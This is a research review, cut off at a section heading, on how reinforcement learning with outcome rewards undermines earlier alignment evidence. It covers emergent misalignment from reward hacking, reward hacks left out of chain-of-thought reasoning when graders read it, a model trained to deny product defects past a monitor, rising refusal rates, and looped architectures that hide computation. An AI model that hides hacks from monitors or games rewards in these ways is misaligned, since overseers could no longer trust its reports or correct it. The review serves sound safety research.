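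Training had not rewarded sabotage, but the result fits a pattern called emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful advice or deceiving people in unrelated settings. The usual explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training picks one of them. On this account, a model rewarded for cheating moves towards the sort of character who cheats and takes on that character's other habits. Some evidence for this comes from researchers at OpenAI, who found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to toxic characters. Pushing the model along these directions made it misbehave across a wide range of tasks.

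MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the model's misalignment with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a more varied set of situations worked better. This matters for old evidence because much of it comes from chat tests, which this model passed while it was still misaligned as an agent.

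They also found a remedy called inoculation prompting. When the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. The model hacked with and without this permission, so hacking alone cannot be sufficient for the broader misalignment. What the model learned about itself also depended on whether the hack broke a rule. This fits the character explanation, since exploiting a loophole with permission does not make someone a cheat.

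The study shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers supplied knowledge of hacks and selected tasks with known holes, whereas developers try to close the holes. Developers have not fully succeeded, since the documents published with recent frontier models still report reward hacking, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This prevented even some hacks that the monitor could not detect, though only in small models with simple monitors.

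### Rewarding good conduct

If training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in other situations, training on good behavior might also generalize. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested this in June 2026. They had a language model write difficult conversations across twelve domains, each with criteria for a good answer. The conversations were designed to call for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. In one, a manager wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, while most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet's firmware for a cosmetic gain.

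The researchers trained two copies of a model, using the same amount of computing for each. One copy trained on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks throughout. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of the mixture with the new conversations and rewarded the traits. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

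Another run confined the 5 per cent to health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain from a very low start, but still a poor score. In one example from the paper, the models were asked how to improve a classifier whose tests required only a high accuracy score. The baseline model suggested making the evaluation function return a constant, while the model trained on beneficial traits suggested training a real classifier.

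A control run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits had significantly improved results on seven of them. The gain therefore came from what the developer rewarded, since exposure to ethical dilemmas was not enough.

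Part of the improvement might come from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It was no worse on the science, mathematics and programming tests they tried, and somewhat better on several.

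It is harder to rule out that the model had become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic or other production use, which should look less like a test. The model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. If the published averages are simple means, the other 37 evaluations must have improved by about 11.5 points, roughly three times as much. Those 37 may just have had more room for improvement. Still, the improvement in how the model treats actual users is probably closer to 3.6 points.

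More basically, the design cannot show whether old alignment evidence is still reliable after standard reinforcement learning, because both copies received nearly the same training of that kind. The comparison measures the effect of the 5 per cent, but not how the other 95 per cent affected whatever alignment the model had before.

In a further experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues deliberately trained models to give bad medical advice and then checked how far the damage spread. The score of a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning fell by 0.36 on a general misalignment test, while that of a model trained with reinforcement learning on beneficial traits fell by only 0.08. The beneficial traits may not be what made the second model's alignment more durable, because the first model had had no reinforcement learning at all. The researchers acknowledge that heavy reinforcement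 learning might entrench some alignment-relevant behaviours in general. If so, it could entrench bad habits too, and they warn against locking in an undesirable character.

### Dispositions set before reinforcement learning

A developer can also try to shape a model before reinforcement learning begins. Language models are trained on a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that turn on their makers, and may learn to associate AIs with that behaviour. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, by training models on synthetic documents about AIs. Documents about misaligned AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often, and documents about aligned AIs made them do so less often. On multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do, models trained on the misaligned documents gave the aligned answer about 60 per cent of the time,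 compared with about 75 per cent for models trained on the aligned documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether the effect survives the training that reasoning models go through. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later stages. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The first was midtrained on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues in which AIs chose the aligned action, about 340 million tokens in total. The second was midtrained on the same number of documents in which AIs chose the misaligned action, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which included reinforcement learning on checkable answers but no safety training. This makes it the cleanest test among these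 experiments of whether an early disposition survives outcome rewards.

The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. In chat evaluations, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, with opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, their average scores did not differ significantly. Training on misaligned examples produced better behaviour on some tests. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind might help a model learn good conduct later.

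This result has two possible explanations, with different implications for old evidence. Reinforcement learning may have removed the disposition, or the documents may have taught the model only how to answer questions about AIs in stories, so it never had much of a disposition to lose. The multiple-choice gap partly survived, which favours the second explanation. Either way, a developer who had measured alignment with those questions before reinforcement learning would have learned very little about the agent it produced.

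In the same experiment, scores on every chat evaluation except one about blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, although none of the training was about safety. This counts against the view that outcome rewards always erode alignment. Better reasoning may help a model work out what a good answer is, but it may also help the model work out that it is being tested, which OpenAI left for later work to control. The study used one set of fictional scenarios and inserted them late, so it does not show that early shaping fails in general. OpenAI says it remains interested in other versions.

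Two pieces of work suggest that the starting point matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to study "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviours that are already common get reinforced more often and become more common still. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. Engels and Nanda found that filtering out examples with a bad trait often failed to remove the trait from the trained model. For two traits, a tendency to get dates wrong and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers worked but deleting the prompts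 did not. Traits can evidently pass from model to model through text that looks harmless, so a developer who wants to reuse evidence also needs to know which models wrote the training examples.

### Measuring what training selects for

All of these experiments compare models after training. They can show that a trait became more common, but finding out why takes a series of further runs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, said in *Apollo Update May 2026* that it had made evaluations its second priority because they cannot be used to predict what the next generation of models will do. It now wants to understand how training produces scheming.

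Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and quantifying the training pressures responsible. People currently argue about these pressures mostly in words, as Byrnes and Roger do, and measurements would let them test each other's claims. The framework's developers report that they verified it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines.

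Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a separate paper from Cambridge, take up the same question and show how an accounting of this kind can work. Give every possible answer a score *s* for some trait, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level *T* is the average score over the answers the model gives. After a training step, each answer has a new probability, and the weight ω is that new probability divided by the old one. The change in the trait level is then

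ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability, and E is the average over the answers the model gave before the step. The formula follows from the definitions because the new average is the old one with each score multiplied by its answer's weight. The weights average 1, so subtracting the old average leaves the covariance.

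The covariance term is called selection. The other term, transmission, covers changes in a given answer's score (Δs) that occur because the network has changed. Such changes are possible if the trait is a pattern inside the network, but not if it is visible in the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Biologists know the formula as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

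As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers have some trait, and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average. The trait level rises to 15 per cent, and the covariance is 0.15 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.05, which accounts for the whole rise. A trait can spread this way without being rewarded directly, as long as it turns up more often in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker.

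They demonstrated it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. In different runs the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and 8 attempts at each. The researchers measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when someone suggested it than when someone suggested a different wrong answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy.

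For a trait visible in the text, the equation is true by definition, so the match mainly shows that a manageable number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. Computing ω also requires the updated model, so the method can explain a run only once it is under way. Predicting an untried run would also require a way to predict the weights from the rewards.

Even so, monitoring the selection term could be much better than waiting for a trait to show up in tests. Suppose a trait appears in 1 per cent of answers, and each training period of equal length multiplies its odds by 1.5. The trait would appear in 7 per cent of answers after five periods, 37 per cent after ten and 82 per cent after fifteen. A test after five periods would find a rare fault, even though the selection pressure had been the same from the start.

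*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to try to predict when training will favour reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get the reward. In the model, a more diverse set of training tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold cut in its starting probability can be offset by multiplying the diversity of tasks by a roughly fixed factor. For language models, this is only a hypothesis. If it holds, a test that finds no reward-seeking before reinforcement learning would be weak reassurance about a model that then trains on a very wide range of tasks.

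### How much of training goes to alignment

Several researchers think the usual order of training is itself the problem. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, the AI researcher Noam Brown presented Stephen McAleer's case for this view and said where he disagreed. McAleer argues that a developer cannot put a model through an enormous amount of reinforcement learning and then align it with a little RLHF at the end, because the model may learn to tell the alignment tasks from everything else and behave well only on those. Brown agrees that a little RLHF at the end is insufficient, but he doubts that agents trained with heavy reinforcement learning pose a fundamentally different problem. He thinks greater capability amplifies faults that developers already know about, such as reward hacking.

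McAleer proposes doing the alignment work during the main reinforcement learning stage and increasing it as that stage grows. One approach is to train a grader against an opponent. The opponent looks for attempts at a task that cheat without appearing to, the grader learns to catch them, and the two improve together. This requires an independent way to know which attempts cheated. Brown points out that a grader trained where such knowledge exists might not be reliable where it doesn't, which is where developers most need the grader.

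Thomas Larsen's more general hypothesis is that the part of training most responsible for a model's capabilities will also determine most of its alignment. Larsen compares current alignment training to a high-school ethics class, a small, separate part of an education mostly about other things. In this argument, what a part of training teaches the model to do matters more than how large that part is. If a model learns to pursue long projects by being rewarded for finishing them, the habits it learns will guide it on the next long project, regardless of what it learned to say about ethics in separate training.

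One objection is that most of the capability may come from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, as in Byrnes's illustrative numbers. Larsen's hypothesis would then imply that the human-like starting point matters most. Another objection is that a model learns nothing about whether to respect human control from coding tasks, even perfectly graded ones, because human control is never at stake in them. Whether training resembles the model's eventual job may also matter more than whether it produced the model's abilities. A coding agent would then learn most about how to behave from coding tasks, while an AI running a large research programme might have had no comparable training.

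The 5 per cent experiment shows that a small share of trait data can have broad effects, which counts against a simple rule that alignment needs a large fraction of the computing. It doesn't settle the question, though, because the trait conversations were part of the main run, as McAleer recommends, rather than added at the end. None of these studies compared the two arrangements directly. To compare them, a developer could give one model the trait data throughout training and another the same data at the end, then test both as agents on tasks unlike any in the alignment training. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result suggests that the second model would do worse, since chat-based training meant to repair their model left it misaligned as an agent.

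### Which old evidence outcome rewards invalidated

The move to outcome rewards did not invalidate all earlier alignment evidence. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, models rewarded for correct mathematics and code scored better on most chat evaluations, but in Anthropic's experiment, a model trained with rewards it could earn by cheating also committed sabotage. Both experiments used outcome-based reinforcement learning, so an evaluator cannot decide whether to trust the old results just by knowing that a developer used this method.

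Reward design explains much of the difference. In the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one commenter points out that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily favour results by any means, because a developer can reward a good result only when the model reached it in an acceptable way. But someone or something has to judge the method, and Hu and colleagues describe how models learn to get past such judges. With inoculation prompting, the same hack had different consequences under different training instructions, so an evaluator would need to see those instructions as well as the reward formula.

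Chat tests became less reliable than other evidence, mainly for judging how a model behaves as an agent. Anthropic's repaired model passed chat tests but remained misaligned in agentic work, and OpenAI's multiple-choice questions separated models whose conduct as agents did not differ. More generally, a good result on one alignment test only weakly predicts a good result on another. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.11. I would not discard the old chat results, since they may still describe how the model talks to people. For a model that will act as an agent, a record of which training tasks it managed to cheat on and what its instructions said about cheating is better evidence than another pass on the same chat tests.

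## Training pressure on written reasoning

A developer can make a model's written reasoning much less useful as evidence just by letting the grader read the chain of thought as well as the final answer. The network, algorithm and training tasks stay the same, and the change may take one line of code, so it has almost no engineering novelty.

Suppose that only 2 of 8 attempts at a coding problem pass, both by tampering with the tests, and that only one of them mentions the tampering in its reasoning. If the grader checks only the result, GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73. If the developer instead gives zero reward to any attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating, the attempt that mentions it drops to −0.38. The other attempt is now the only success in the group, and its advantage rises to +2.65. The developer was trying to discourage cheating, but training now reinforces the unmentioned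 cheating about 50 per cent more strongly.

### Why written reasoning became evidence

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a high layer's result can reach a low layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A network with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain is about 100,000 steps. Korbak and colleagues describe the text as the model's working memory.

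People can usually read this working memory because pretraining taught the model to use words much as people do, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will stay readable. A model could in principle give the words private meanings, or write harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happened inside the network.

Outcome-based training does not score the reasoning, so a model can write things there that would lower its reward if they appeared in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. The model may write them down because it needs to reason in text to solve the problem, or only because it tends to. Training can remove the tendency, but as long as the architecture stays the same, it can't remove the need for text on a hard enough problem. Korbak and colleagues did not know how much each had contributed to the success of monitoring so far. They also left open whether the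 worst harms require long reasoning, though they thought planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do.

### How a developer could lose it

Korbak and colleagues expected the legibility of written reasoning to be fragile, partly because outcome-based training relies less on text that people have written or rated. In some older experiments, language models trained on outcome rewards drifted from readable English. A developer could also grade the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter, tidier or less offensive, or adopt an architecture that can reason at length without words.

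Indirect pressure is harder to notice. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also make the reasoning look good. Raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. Even a careful developer can create this pressure by reading the reasoning to find flaws in the training tasks and then fixing them. The remaining flaws are the ones the reasoning did not reveal, so repeating this over several training runs can select for models that exploit flaws without mentioning them.

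Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model), and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability fell during a training run, for instance, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, because companies that showed it might make it look safe to avoid embarrassment.

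### When the grader reads the reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested direct pressure in 2025, and Korbak and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning. Baker's team had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, on coding tasks. GPT-4o could detect reward hacking far better this way than by watching only the model's actions and outputs. The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better aligned agents, but with too much of it, agents kept cheating without showing signs of it in their reasoning.

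Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in one of Google's own training runs. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the training put pressure on the model's visible thoughts. The share of reward hacks that were silent, or not mentioned in the reasoning, rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent at the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the reasoning mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

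If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a 10 per cent fall when the total had risen by 26 per cent.

This is one small run, so the size of the effect may not generalise. The comparison run makes the result persuasive because it suggests that pressure on the thoughts caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

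### When only the answer counts

The obvious lesson is that developers should never grade the reasoning. This seems to be good advice, but it isn't sufficient. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks and graded only the output. For each task they trained one copy of the model with a correct reward and another with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

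- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward paid for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward paid for preferring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- In the coding task, the flawed reward paid for programs that passed some of the tests but not all of them.

A separate AI monitor then read the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. Models trained with the flawed rewards hacked in 87 per cent of their outputs on average, compared with 5 per cent for the correctly trained ones. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger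 monitor helped only slightly, and not at all in the judging task, where the reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response.

Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt so that it no longer contradicted the reward. Monitorability still remained low on average, although it rose for one of the three models. In their experiments, monitorability stayed low as hacking spread; it did not fall from a high level.

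These hacks were also easy. Exceeding a word limit or favouring one company takes few steps, so the models didn't need to write about it and would have revealed the hacks only if they tended to think out loud. The result is therefore weak evidence about misbehaviour that requires planning, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, but much stronger evidence about harmful acts that are simple to carry out. There will be more of these simple harmful acts as companies let AI systems take more high-stakes actions.

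Adding a KL penalty, an even more routine choice, can have a similar effect. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used open models to repeat Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking and sabotage. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), reports that with the penalty, the model learned to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A likely explanation is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Reasoning that still reads like the reference model's honest attempts incurs a smaller penalty, so training can change what the model does with less penalty than changing what it writes beforehand. The models showed more of the wider misalignment without the penalty, so a developer can't expect a safer model just by leaving it out.

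### Whether models can hide their reasoning deliberately

The results of these experiments could have occurred without any model hiding anything on purpose. A model that could control its written reasoning at will would be a more serious problem for monitoring, because it could make that reasoning look good whenever it suspected that someone was reading.

The evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning is fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The frontier models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail. The conference version, *Reasoning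 Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 per cent of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning reduced that control. In one small open model, the control score fell more than tenfold during outcome-based training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores only slightly. Korbak and colleagues feared that more outcome-based training would make reasoning less readable. These results suggest that it also makes the reasoning harder for a model to manipulate.

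OpenAI acknowledges that following a harmless instruction is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention, and a model might be better at one than the other. Some models also do considerably better. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

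Past training may explain some of the differences in scores. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, who ran the study with OpenAI, posted a summary online. A commenter there, apparently one of them, guessed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored high because its training had put pressure on its reasoning, and that later Claude models scored lower because their training had not. If this is right, an unusually high score is a reason to ask what the graders could see during training.

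A low score doesn't rule out the failures that Yan and Hewitt found. A model with no control over its reasoning can still hack without mentioning it, because the reasoning was never about the hack.

### Training a model to be monitorable

If training can separate a model's reasoning from its actions, it may also be able to reconnect them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, start from the idea that useful reasoning should help a reader predict the answer. They measure this with conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer once the problem is known. To estimate it, they sample several attempts at the same problem and give each one the reward

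(1 / answer length) × [log p(answer | problem, own reasoning) − log(average p(answer | problem, reasoning) over all attempts)]

Suppose there are four attempts and each answer is one token long. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. Reasoning such as "Output code", which could come before almost any program, would get very little reward.

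A model could also raise this score by reasoning in a private code that it can use but people can't understand. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far training can change the probability of an answer given a particular piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings. They also concentrate training on the least informative attempts, so the model can't do well just by improving reasoning that was already clear. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one.

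The researchers tested the repair on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately damaged. One had learned to keep its reasoning short, which saves money. Over 200 training steps, an AI judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56 per cent of that loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24 per cent, so the abstract's claim of "most or all" overstates the recovery for this model.

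The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour. One was a coding model trained against a monitor. The second was a customer-support model trained only on documents that taught it to deny product defects and described a monitor that checked its reasoning for signs of this. Nobody had graded its reasoning or shown it examples of concealment.

| Cause of the damage | Misbehaviour before repair | After | Share the monitor caught before repair | After |
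|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a monitor | 86.3% of programs were hacks | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | 55.6% of replies denied a defect | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For the coding model, undetected hacks fell from about 85 per cent of all programs to 17 per cent. Most of this drop came from the model hacking less often. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4 per cent of hacks, the figure would still have fallen to 26 per cent. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model does the same thing but its reasoning now shows it, from replacement, where it does something else. Replacement is welcome, but it means that behavioural tests from before the repair measured a model that acted differently.

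The method also helped undamaged models. One monitor read partial reasoning from responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether each response would be unsafe. Its accuracy rose from 60.5 to 70.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But much written reasoning still seems to have little effect on the answer. On difficult science questions, only 42 per cent of an undamaged model's chains of thought contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of its final answer, and the repair method raised this to at most 46 per cent. Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that their gains survive further training, or that the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

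Yan and Hewitt tried a different fix. After a first training run, another AI system compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describes what the reward seems to favour. The developer then trains the model again, adding this description to half the prompts when the model makes its attempts. The training teaches the model to produce the same reasoning without the description. This raised the share of hacks that the monitor flagged from 18 to 85 per cent. But the models still hacked in 79 per cent of outputs, and the monitor raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task. I would use this method to find out what a model is learning from a reward, not to produce a model for release.

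### What a developer would need to disclose

A system card might report that a monitor flagged 9 reward hacks per 1,000 tasks. If the monitor catches 88.8 per cent of hacks, the true number is about 10. A monitor could have done that at the start of Google's run by catching every hack the reasoning mentioned. The true number is about 14 at 63.6 per cent, the figure for the end of that run, and 50 at Yan and Hewitt's 18 per cent. To compare this count with the next model's, the developer has to show that the catch rate has not changed. That requires a way to identify hacks without relying on the reasoning, such as tests the model never saw. The developer should also run the same monitor on the old and new models and publish its false alarms, because a monitor can catch every hack by flagging everything.

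The tasks in this comparison should include some that the model can't do without writing and some that it can. A good catch rate on tasks that require writing would suggest that this need still makes the model's reasoning visible to a monitor. On the other tasks, the catch rate depends on the model's tendency to think out loud, which the next round of training could change.

Test results alone would not explain a change, so the developer should also disclose what each grader, including any AI judge or human rater, could see at every stage of training. A promise not to grade the reasoning, like the one OpenAI has made for its frontier models, is a useful start, but reasoning can still leak into grading by accident. Yan and Hewitt list such leakage among the threats to monitorability, and cite an investigation of these accidents that OpenAI researchers published in May 2026. A strict promise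 would also rule out the repair that Anwar and colleagues propose, which trains the reasoning directly. Disclosing what kind of pressure the reasoning was under, and for how much of the training, would be more informative than a promise.

In several of the experiments, training damaged the reasoning even though no grader read it, so the disclosure would also have to cover other factors, such as penalties for length or for drifting from a reference model, known flaws in the rewards, and training documents that describe monitoring. The developer should say whether it found the flaws by reading the reasoning, because that method misses flaws that the reasoning doesn't mention. If the new model learned from another model's transcripts, the same questions apply to that model.

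Some of this is already public. OpenAI said it would report how well its models control their reasoning, alongside their monitorability, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google's pair of runs is a better example for the rest, because it shows how one training choice affected the reasoning. The remaining item is how much the new model can work out without writing anything. A record of what the graders saw can't establish this, because it depends on the model's architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers said in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

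## GPT-6 Astra and hidden computation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. About two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, dates from 2018, but some safety researchers saw its use in Astra as a disaster for monitoring. Others thought it mattered no more than making the model somewhat larger. Much of the argument was about hidden serial depth, the number of sequential computing steps a model can take without writing any text.

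### How a looped transformer works

Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about language-model design, explains the mechanism using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. Like any transformer, it turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, in this case 22. An ordinary transformer would then use the result to predict the next token, but Nanbeige runs the vectors through the same 22 layers a second time before predicting it.

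Every token therefore goes through 44 layers of processing, but the developer has to store the weights of only 22. This saves memory but not computing, since two passes take about as much computing as one pass through 44 different layers. In experiments that Raschka describes, reusing layers improved a model's results on mathematics problems that take several steps of reasoning, but hardly changed how much it could memorise.

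An older design, the recurrent neural network, also reuses its weights, but it does so from one token to the next, updating a hidden state that it carries forward through the text. After 10,000 tokens, that state may depend on 10,000 successive updates that no one can read. A looped transformer stops repeating each time it produces a token, and it passes to the next token only what an ordinary transformer would. Korbak and colleagues argue that long reasoning has to go through the text. Their argument therefore still applies to a looped transformer, although the model can do more computation before it has to write, but not to a network that carries a hidden memory across the whole text.

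Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to count the difference. For a standard transformer, the hidden serial depth is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is how many numbers each token's vector contains, context length is how many tokens the model can take in at once, and both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. The logarithms appear because a computer that adds numbers in pairs needs only log₂ *n* rounds to add up *n* of them. A hypothetical model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps per layer, or 5,504 in total.

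| Design | Hidden serial depth |
|---|---|
| 64 layers, writing a 1,000-token chain of thought | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run twice for each token | 5,504 |
| 64 layers, run four times for each token | 22,016 |
| 64 layers, passing on its internal state instead of a token for 1,000 steps | 5,504,000 |

Writing more text doesn't add to the total, because the count restarts with each written token. Doubling the width would add only 256 steps. An ordinary transformer can therefore become much larger without becoming much deeper in this sense. A design that carries hidden states across the text, however, gets a thousand times deeper over a thousand steps.

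### An old idea in a new place

The model in the 2018 Universal Transformers paper applied one layer repeatedly, and a small trained function determined how many times each token went through it. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two layers at the start, two at the end, and four in the middle that can repeat as a group. A token goes through 132 layers with 32 repetitions and 260 with 64. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

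Looping brings useful but modest gains. Raschka cites a September 2026 study that compared looped and conventional models with roughly equal computing per token, total parameters and memory. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same loss. In engineering terms, a looped Astra would be an established method applied to a much larger model.

### What OpenAI confirmed

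The Information reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep Astra's written reasoning legible. It did not report that Astra had stopped reasoning in words. According to the passages that *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes, the loss of visible reasoning "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra", and the concern is about developers who take the technique much further.

Jakub Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, denied that the company was using models that think in "neuralese" instead of words.

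Sources differ on whether OpenAI has confirmed that Astra uses looping. Jeremy Kahn, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026), reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited how far Astra uses a looped architecture. Raschka considers looping highly likely but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Constantin mentions a separate report, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company deliberately limited what people can see of the model's outputs in order to improve its capabilities. Nobody outside the company knows how many loops Astra uses, but *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four.

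### Whether OpenAI could turn up the depth

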